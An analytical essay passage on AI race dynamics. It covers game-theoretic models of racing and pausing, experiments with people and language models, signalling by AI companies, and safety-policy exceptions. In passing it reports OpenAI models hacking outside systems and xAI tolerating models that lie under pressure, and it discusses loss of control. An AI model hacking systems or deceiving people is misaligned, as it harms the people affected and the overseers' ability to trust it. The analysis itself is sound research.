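In the column where the states may do either, each will pause if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. These are low thresholds for anyone who thinks that losing control could mean extinction. They are lower still when the winner's advantage is smaller or luck plays a larger part. In the evenly matched case, for example, doubling the parameter for luck reduces the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. (Roussel and colleagues describe this parameter as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always wins.)

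The same conditions can be used to calculate how likely a state must think disaster is before it will stop racing. Suppose losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the leader's chance of winning is 73 per cent, and the speed gained by racing stays the same. Both states are then willing to stop together if each believes that racing carries at least a 5.7 per cent risk of losing control. Above 8.6 per cent, the leader would pause even if the laggard raced, and the laggard would then pause too.

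Roussel and colleagues do not consider states that disagree about the danger, but their payoffs are enough to work out an example. If the leader puts the risk at 10 per cent and the laggard at 3 per cent, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard then wins 62 per cent of the time instead of 27. If the leader's estimate is correct, its pause lowers the chance of disaster from 10 to about 6 per cent. But the pause also makes the more optimistic state the likely winner, so selfish teams can face a problem similar to the unilateralist's curse.

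The model favors a moratorium in one respect by assuming that states that pause still develop superintelligence, one of them still wins, and nothing goes wrong. A real pause might leave some of the danger in place or postpone the benefits indefinitely, and either would make it less attractive. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as worse, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This is fair evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government's C has passed 2.8.

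### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with equally selfish teams. In his model, two teams decide when to launch an AGI. The chance that it is safe is π, the prize is V, the loser's share of the prize is S, launching costs I, and a disaster costs each team D. The payoffs are:

team that launches: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

team that waits: SπV − (1 − π)D

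The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, as the danger term did in the two-country game against a fast rival. Launching first is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), whatever the value of D.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 20, the chance of safety is 80 per cent, launching costs 8, a disaster costs 100 and the loser gets nothing. Launching is then worth −12 and waiting −20, so the team launches even though it expects a net loss. If a disaster is ten times worse, the payoffs become −192 and −200, and launching is still better by 8.

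In this example, a team launches once the prize is above 10, but launching has a positive expected value only above 35. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With the worse disaster, it stretches from 10 to 260. Tan is right that the region grows with the severity of the catastrophe, but the point at which teams launch stays at 10. A worse catastrophe therefore makes more of their launches irrational from the viewpoint of both teams together, without making them launch sooner.

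The result depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will launch anyway, with the same chance of failure, so waiting does not make a disaster less likely. If waiting made the eventual launch even five percentage points safer, the size of the disaster would matter again. The team would still launch if that size were 100, but it would wait if it were above 160.

Roussel and colleagues assume that restraint makes a difference even against a rival that is certain to race. In the evenly matched case, a state that pauses alone still wins 18 per cent of the time, with a safe outcome when it does. This cuts the risk of disaster from 15 to about 12 per cent. Because the improvement is small, C has to reach 8.9 before pausing alone is worthwhile. If the contest were so decisive that the state could never win after pausing, no value of C would be high enough, and Tan's result would hold. The size of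 the risk also matters to the firms that Fudenberg and Koh study, because a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down.

Tan's assumption fits the last days of a close race better than its early years. If a team learns that an equally advanced rival will launch tomorrow, whether or not it is safe, the team can't do much by waiting. With a year left, it may be able to influence its rival and could also work on its own precautions.

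Even in Tan's model, teams respond to one belief about danger, the chance π that their AGI will be safe, because an AGI that fails brings no prize. If teams lowered their estimate of π from 80 per cent to 40, the prize would have to be above 20 instead of 10 for them to launch. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would hardly slow the race, since it would only change how bad teams think a disaster would be. That seems too pessimistic if the accident also convinces teams that they can't control their systems.

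Tan would close the gap by changing the parts of the payoffs that don't cancel. A team could be required to deposit money, which it would lose if it launched without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice D. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if D is the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still raise the launch point. Sharing the prize also works. In the example, the loser would have to receive 42 per cent of the prize for the teams to wait until a launch was worthwhile for the two of them together.

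### Teams that trust only themselves

If a team thinks that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the cost of disaster comes back into Tan's calculation, but on the side of launching. With nothing for the loser, the advantage of launching over waiting becomes:

πV − I + D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If the team in the example believes it has an 80 per cent chance of safety and its rival has 70 per cent, the premium is 10, and the team would now launch even if the prize were worth nothing. With the worse disaster the premium is 100, so the team that fears catastrophe most is in the greatest hurry. A team that trusted its rival more than itself would have a negative premium and a reason to wait. This attitude is probably rare among people who start AGI companies.

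Two rivals can each believe that they are the safer one, and at most one of them is right. Tan treats this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the two problems differ in what the teams disagree about. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an act doesn't depend on who performs it, so the teams in their model disagree only about whether anyone should launch, while teams with a saviour premium disagree about who should. A majority vote would do little to settle that disagreement, since each team would vote for itself.

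### Is racing in anyone's interest?

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, makes a broader case that racing harms the racer. They grant that AGI may come soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who the owner is, and that others are racing. But they argue that racing increases several separate dangers. People could lose control of an AGI or misuse it, and a state that seems about to win might provoke a preventive war. Rapid change could also overwhelm institutions, or lead people to gradually hand over power to AI systems.

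These dangers would also affect the winner, and because they rest on different assumptions, rejecting one does not rule out the others. For example, if there were five independent dangers and racing raised the chance of each from 2.5 to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 12 to 23 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the first AGI would bring total dominance. They argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race, whereas cooperation, and perhaps some forms of deterrence, could make them less likely to.

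The best reply is that the rival will race whatever one does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may then be justified, but they think it implausible that a team could be certain of this, and in 2025 they doubted that a race had begun. At the end of 2026, that doubt is harder to hold about the leading American companies, although it may still be reasonable about governments. Even against a rival that is sure to race, pausing can be the better choice. In the moratorium model, the leader with a 73 per cent chance prefers to pause against a racing laggard once C is above 4.3. The reply works best for a team that has almost no chance of winning if it is careful but a good chance if it takes risks.

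Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need powerful AI systems, both to study and to help do the research, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present this as one of the main arguments for it. The argument is a good reason to build capable systems at some point, but it does little to justify shortening the tests on them.

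## Teams that are careful only if their rivals are

A team can intend to be safe on the condition that its rivals are safe too. Such a team will give up speed for safety, but not if that means losing the race. Some AI companies' safety policies allow for such a condition. The countries in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game had a severe form of it, since each switched permanently to the fast pace once the other did. A more forgiving team copies its rival's last move.

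If two teams copy each other's last move and both start the same way, safe or unsafe, they stay that way. If one starts safe and the other doesn't, they swap moves every round, and half of all moves are unsafe. The outcome therefore depends on the first move, which each team has to make before seeing what its rival does.

### How unsafe conduct spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of teams that race in pairs and copy the strategies that earn the most. In each round, a team works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs something and moves the team forward one step, while unsafe work is free and moves it s steps (1.5 in the main example). Each round brings a small income, and the first team to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, which is more likely the more of its rounds are unsafe.

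The teams follow one of three strategies. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional teams start safe and then copy their rival's last move. From time to time a team compares its payoff with another team's, and adopts the other's strategy with a probability of:

1/(1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs guide imitation. When β is 0, a team has a 50 per cent chance of copying another, whatever their payoffs. When β is 0.1, it has a 73 per cent chance of copying a team whose payoff is 10 higher than its own. Teams also occasionally try a random strategy. They don't have to work out a best response, because strategies with higher payoffs become common through imitation.

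With a prize of 10,000 and a race that takes a safe team 100 rounds, two safe teams earn 50 each per round. An unsafe team beats a safe one in 67 rounds, so it earns 150 per round if it avoids a setback. Leaving out the small income from each round, the payoffs are:

| Risk of a setback | Each of two safe teams | Each of two unsafe teams | Unsafe team against a safe one | Safe team against an unsafe one |
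|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, the teams earn more if they are all unsafe. At 60 per cent they would earn more if they were all safe, but each gains by being unsafe. At 70 per cent a team does better to stay safe if its rival is safe, but unsafe conduct still takes over. In a large population, the strategy that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals tends to spread. Against that mix, at a risk of 70 per cent, safe teams average 25 and unsafe teams about 34.

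In general, the teams are better off playing safe when the risk is above 1 − 1/s, but safe conduct spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful only there. With five teams in each race, the upper limit rises to 94 per cent, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from the rest.

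Adding the conditional strategy does not change either limit. A conditional team that meets an unsafe one falls behind in the first round, then matches its rival's speed and never closes the gap. The unsafe team still wins the whole prize, so the conditional team does no better than one that is always safe. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with ordinary repeated dilemmas, where copying the other player's last move helps cooperation to spread. In those games, a player who cheats loses the benefit of cooperation in every later round, but in a short race for a large prize, the later rounds are worth very little.

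This result depends on how decisive a one-round lead is. If a conditional team that had switched to unsafe work had an even chance of winning the prize and bore the same risk as its rival, the same method would give an upper limit of 33 per cent instead of 78, and the dilemma zone would disappear. Conditional intentions are therefore much more useful in a race where a team can catch up after a slow start.

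Conditional teams also matter more in a very long race, where the income from each round outweighs the prize. If nobody detects unsafe work, always-safe teams hold their own against unsafe ones only when the risk is above 64 per cent, whereas conditional teams do so above 25 per cent. The 25 per cent figure is too low, because the model's payoffs leave out the risks a conditional team takes while copying an unsafe rival. Including them would raise the limit to 50 per cent.

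How safely teams act also depends on which teams compete with each other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed always-safe and always-unsafe teams on networks where each team raced only against its neighbours. When every team had the same number of neighbours, little changed. When a few teams had many rivals and most had few, unsafe conduct became much less common for almost all combinations of risk and speed. They suggest that regulators could influence the whole population by intervening with a few teams. They did not include conditional teams, so it is unclear whether the same networks would help those.

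These models can show which habits would spread among teams that copy successful ones. They are a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable, because a team that has a setback loses only its winnings. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback wipes out the safe rival's earnings too. The limits for a short race stayed the same, because a team that has lost the prize has almost nothing left to lose. If each unsafe team also lost 750 (in the table's units) in a setback, two teams would be better off safe at any risk above 3 per cent, rather than above 33 per cent.

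### Promising before the race starts

One way to help safe teams is to let them punish unsafe ones, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. In the 2020 model, punishing a rival slows both teams. Punishment can make safe conduct spread in the dilemma zone, but it can also suppress unsafe work at low levels of risk, where the model counts such work as beneficial. By the time anyone knows the true risk, it may be too late to choose the right rule.

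Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, therefore limited punishment to teams that break a promise. Before each race, two teams can agree to be safe throughout, and the agreement holds only if both accept. The model has five strategies:

| Before the race | During the race |
|---|---|
| Promises | Safe if the rival also promised, otherwise unsafe |
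| Promises | The same, and punishes a rival that breaks its promise |
| Promises | Always unsafe |
| Refuses | Always safe |
| Refuses | Always unsafe |

The first two strategies are conditional intentions, but they depend on the rival's promise instead of its last move. A team that refuses to promise faces an unsafe rival from the first round, so it gains no lead by refusing.

Teams that refuse to make a promise and work unsafely become the most common at low risk, punishers at intermediate risk, and teams that work safely without any promise at high risk. Each outcome is close to the best one for the racers as a group.

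The penalty has to slow the cheat much more than the punisher. In one version, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, and the punisher overtakes within three rounds of the first penalty. In another version, the punisher's speed falls to 0, so it can never catch up, and some teams that promise and cheat survive. Han and colleagues find similar results when an outside institution imposes the penalty, so that the safe team doesn't lose speed. With a weaker penalty, the institution has less effect in the dilemma zone.

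All of this assumes that a team can tell whether its rival is keeping the promise and, if not, slow the rival down before the race is won. Reporting a competitor to the press might damage its reputation, but seems unlikely to cut its research speed by two-thirds within one round of development.

### What people did in the same game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a version of this race on people, without promises or penalties. The researchers recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant acted as a company and could see the rival's previous move, progress and accumulated risk.

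A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. An unsafe move also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival it earned 2.4, compared with 1 for a safe move, and against an unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players split it.

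The winner then faced a possible setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players who lost the race faced no such risk. For players who never changed their move, the expected earnings were:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
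|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher levels of risk, a player who had to choose one move for the whole race would want to make the same choice as their rival. But players who can change their moves can do better by exploiting a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who is unsafe once and then safe for the rest of the race wins by half a step, with a 10 per cent risk of a setback. The expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for always being safe. Unconditional safety is never an equilibrium when conditional strategies are available.

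The researchers had registered two predictions in advance. They expected people to be safer at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, but players in both groups were unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to affect how they played. Before the race, each participant had chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70, but this choice did not predict how often they would be unsafe.

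After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10 per cent version, in which 64 per cent of moves were unsafe. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the main analysis, which accounted for earlier moves, position in the race and personal characteristics. The three versions are also hard to compare because the researchers ran them at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version.

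The better predictors came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. A player's odds of making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. This looks like a conditional intention, but two players who are both unsafe by habit will also seem to be responding to each other. When the researchers accounted for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the effect of the rival's move was less than half as large for players who had just been safe themselves, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

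The evidence for fear of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant, and only when the analysis included players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates instead show leaders as slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Players who were behind also had another reason to take risks. If they had given up on winning, they could collect the higher income from unsafe moves without any danger of a setback.

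The researchers compared the results with an evolutionary model that adds a fourth strategy, a conditional player who opens with an unsafe move. With strong imitation, the model predicts that unsafe play is very common at low risk and almost disappears at 90 per cent risk. People's unsafe play showed no such drop. To match their behaviour, the researchers had to weaken imitation and make random changes of strategy more frequent. This match only modestly supports the model, because enough randomness pushes any prediction towards half safe and half unsafe.

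The experiment shows that people can be unsafe more than half the time even when this is likely to cost them the prize. It doesn't show that competition caused this, because every participant had a rival. The participants were also online volunteers with an average age of about 28, not AI developers, and the most they could lose was a few pounds. Above all, only the winner was in danger. In an AGI race, a team that comes second would be in danger too, and a team that cares about other people would have a reason for restraint that was missing here.

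### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 sets of moves from each model with those of the 340 people. They also trained a statistical model on each group to predict the next move from five facts, and measured how much each fact contributed. The last column of the table shows how much the rival's previous move contributed.

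| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost exactly as often as people were, but its rival's last move was of little use in predicting its next one. The totals alone don't show this difference. The figure for Claude Opus 5 overstates how much it responded to its rival. Both it and the copy it played against were unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10 per cent and almost never at 90, so the rival's move mostly indicated the level of risk. The predictions for people were also poor, only slightly better than chance, so the 48 per cent is a large share of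 a small amount of predictive power.

The three Gemini models were unsafe less often as the maximum risk rose. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, went from 100 per cent unsafe at the lowest risk to 54 per cent at the highest. GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 per cent at every level.

Pham and colleagues sorted all the sets of moves into eleven common patterns. Every pattern occurred among the people, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into only three. The difference is real, but the comparison favours people because it sets hundreds of individuals against repeated runs of one model, which may be more like asking one person to play 60 times.

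Describing an attitude to risk to the models affected their choices far more than people's own measured attitudes affected theirs. The researchers gave some models a description of the company's executive, at six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the share of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models probably treated the description as an instruction, so we can infer little from this about any intentions of their own.

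Position in the race had no consistent effect on safety. In races with three to five players and no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the executive was described as risk-loving, the model was unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because unsafe moves put a player in the lead. The same problem makes the effect of position among people hard to interpret.

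It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. In a separate test, an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models in the table may have done better, but their moves alone are not enough to tell. Results like these describe how particular models respond to particular prompts and are not a substitute for evidence about the people who run AI companies.

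### Role-played races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams, usually representing two states and two technology companies, work towards radically transformative AI. Each turn, the teams commit to their policies and research spending before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep these choices secret. Each team has its own conditions for victory, but under some conditions everyone loses. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

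Many of the players had good reason to want a cooperative outcome. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common.

Even so, the companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Cooperation was usually possible only when a government imposed it, for instance by nationalising a company or partnering with it. Some teams did agree to slow down and concentrate on safety, but they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common.

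Secrecy may explain part of the contrast with the models of conditional play. A team that intends to match its rivals' caution has to know what they are doing. In the experiment, each player saw the rival's last move on a screen, but in Intelligence Rising, a team could promise restraint and secretly put its researchers to work on something else. Even a partner that meant to keep its own promise therefore had reason to doubt the other team's.

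Role-play can also bring out moves that simpler games leave out. In these exercises, teams often stole each other's model weights, the files that contain a trained AI. Races often ended with companies and states split into national blocs and the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. In the models of Han and colleagues, a team that falls behind can speed up or, in versions with penalties, slow its rival down, but it can't steal the rival's work.

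How often something happened in these games is weak evidence of how likely it is in reality. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of the players' actions, and were among the study's authors. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

Running the games made the facilitators more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to think that a good outcome often requires such guarantees between states with opposing ideologies. A guarantee like this would make losing less frightening, which could make it easier for a state to stay careful while unsure what its rival is doing.

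## Stated intentions and actual conduct

A team that wants to match its rivals' caution has to guess how careful they are, often from little more than what they say. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes public commitments to safe or beneficial AI from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, but a company that cared only about winning could have made the same statements.

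Suppose a reputation for being careful is worth 3 to any team, because it attracts recruits, customers or friendly regulators, and a team can get this reputation by signing a pledge. If signing costs a careful team 1 and a win-first team 2, both sign, and outsiders learn nothing from the signatures. If it costs the win-first team 4, only the careful team signs. Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that cost the speaker nothing. A costly signal is an act that reveals a team's aim because it would cost a team with a different aim too much. The pledge that both teams signed wasn't a costly signal, even though it cost them something.

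The example assumes that the public takes every signatory at its word. Suppose instead that half of all teams are win-first, and that a signature is worth 3 times the probability that the signatory is careful. Signing still costs careful teams 1 and win-first teams 2. If every team signed, a signature would be worth only 1.5, so win-first teams would stop signing. If no win-first teams signed, it would be worth 3, so they would start again. The two effects balance when win-first teams sign half the time. Two-thirds of signatories are then careful, compared with half of all teams, so even a weak pledge carries a little information when the public is sceptical.

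The more the world rewards caution, the more a team must sacrifice for its signal of caution to be credible. If being thought careful were worth 5, a team that puts winning first would sign even the pledge that sets it back 4. Amodei reports that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, good practices should spread, but adopting one would be weaker evidence of a company's aims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a similar problem among the recruits. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so other companies may overestimate how much candidates care about those practices.

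### Four ways to pay for a promise

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, sorts costly signals by how the sender pays:

| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Loses standing if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Accepts the full cost from the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
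| Instalment costs | Goes on paying in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Pays at once but may earn the money back | Research into more interpretable models |

Research that pays for itself is poor evidence that a company puts safety first. A company that puts profit first would also fund work on interpretable models if it expected customers to prefer them.

Tying hands works only if somebody notices when a team breaks its promise. Suppose a team loses 5 in trust each time outsiders catch it breaking the promise. A careful team expects to break it 10 per cent of the time and a win-first team 90 per cent. If outsiders notice every breach, the careful team expects to lose 0.5 and the win-first team 4.5, so if making the promise earns a reputation worth 3, only the careful team makes it. If outsiders notice half the breaches, the expected losses fall to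 0.25 and 2.25, and both teams make it. A right to rewrite the promise has a similar effect. If a team can openly revise an inconvenient promise at a loss of 2, the win-first team expects to lose only 1.8.

CSET's study covers language model releases, including Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something similarly capable. The study classes this delay as an instalment cost that showed a willingness to avoid frantic corner-cutting. Helen Toner, one of the study's authors, was then on the board of OpenAI, the rival whose ChatGPT had set off the rush. The delay probably lost Anthropic early customers, so it is better evidence of the company's intentions than a mission statement would be.

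Signals can also mean different things to different audiences. *Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that a signal's meaning can shift once people have perverse incentives to send it. A lab's decision whether to publish research can also be hard to interpret. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published its findings on making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. A win-first lab would refuse to publish, but so might a safety-first lab that feared what others would do with the findings.

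### What projects said they wanted

In a 2017 survey, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute identified 45 AGI projects in 30 countries. Where he could tell what a project was for, its stated goal was usually to benefit humanity or to advance knowledge. Most of the projects were not visibly working on AGI safety. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum updated the survey in 2020 and counted 72 projects in 37 countries. Both surveys are out of date, since they predate Anthropic and xAI, but they show that stated good intentions were already common.

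OpenAI made a much more specific promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead). In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, OpenAI promised to have no enmity towards a careful rival. A win-first team would have to give up a lot to keep that promise.

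The Charter's promise was much easier for OpenAI to make because OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. A typical trigger in the Charter is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but the details are left to case-by-case agreements. In September 2026, when Karpf judged Anthropic to be ahead, OpenAI was launching a new range of more autonomous products and reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not close enough to AGI or did not meet the Charter's description. As long as nobody outside the company can check those judgements, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

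### Safeguards with an exit

Company safety policies are more detailed than charters. They usually name dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set out the safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. Several also describe what the company may do if its rivals are less careful.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if the safeguards for them weren't ready. It would loosen this commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if any other developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because it reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger.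 If it did so, it would also press the American government to regulate.

The February 2026 version dropped Anthropic's promise to stop even if others continued. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

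Anthropic gave a similar explanation later in 2026, saying that a pause by one lab would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. Stephen Downes quotes the statement in a commentary on Amodei's September essay.

Anthropic's condition about leading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing if it was behind a careful rival, while Anthropic would consider slowing down if it was ahead. If both companies acted on these terms and agreed about who was ahead, the leader could slow down without being overtaken by the other. In practice, each would have to trust the other to judge whether its own condition applied.

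OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has its own exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and say that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

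In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta measures a model's danger by whether it would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. Once a rival has released an equally capable model, Meta's own is less likely to meet that standard. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 focuses on test scores. It allows the company to deploy a model that is dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure.

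These exceptions don't prove bad faith, since a company that stays strict while everyone else is lax may lose the race without making anyone safer, as the careful team does in some of the models. But they also make the policies easier to sign. Suppose there are five companies, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being lax whatever its rivals do. Each then has a 59 per cent chance of having at least one lax rival, which would allow it to relax too. If all five use the exception whenever they can, one lax company is enough to make them all lax.

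OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the lax developer would limit such a slide if OpenAI applied it strictly. The result also depends on whether companies can see what their rivals do. An exception that applies only after a rival has publicly released a dangerous system is harder to abuse than one that applies when a company suspects a rival of carelessness.

### What people said in private

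Private statements can be better evidence of a team's aims, because the people making them have a smaller audience to impress. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, has made many such statements public. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, then effectively OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and others that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to keep sharing its science as it got closer to building AI. In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy, partly because it would help with recruitment. Musk agreed.

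The email's author thought that a policy the public could take as a sign of generosity was also useful for hiring. This doesn't show that the founders were insincere about benefiting everyone, but at least in this case, the private aim was narrower than many outsiders would have guessed from the name.

Court filings that became public in January 2026 include 2017 diary entries by Greg Brockman, another founder and now OpenAI's president. In one, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI responded that Musk had quoted the diary selectively. A private diary can reveal intentions that public statements don't, but a wish to be rich doesn't rule out a wish to be careful. What OpenAI's leaders did when the two conflicted would be better evidence of the company's aims.

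Some evidence on that point comes from 2026. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, it is stronger evidence than the diary because it concerns a decision. However, it doesn't show whether the executives disregarded a danger they recognised or didn't believe the warnings.

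Resignations also make private judgements public. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei published his September call for a slowdown days after an Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns. Someone who gives up a well-paid job probably means what they say about the danger, but outsiders learn more from a resignation about the employee's beliefs than about the company's aims.

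### A letter from inside the race

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

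The statement had 1,171 signatures at one point, and Willison later counted 1,324. He lists Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, so some of them had influence over their companies' decisions. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

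Signing the statement required little of the signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) calls its language careful and slightly vague, and suggests that the signatories may have had the regulatory climate in mind. They asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, so a company could support the request and still oppose every actual slowdown.

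Non-binding statements can still change what teams do if the teams' interests overlap enough. In the earlier two-country game with the higher danger cost of 3, suppose a team says it will be careful, and its rival believes it and is careful in return. The team then earns 6 by keeping its word and 5 by breaking it. With the lower danger cost of 1, breaking its word would earn it 7, so its rival would have no reason to believe the statement.

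Even with the higher cost, the statement proves nothing about the speaker's plans. A team that has already decided to go fast would make the same statement, because it still gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if its rival is careful. The statement can, however, give two teams that both fear the danger a reason to expect care from each other.

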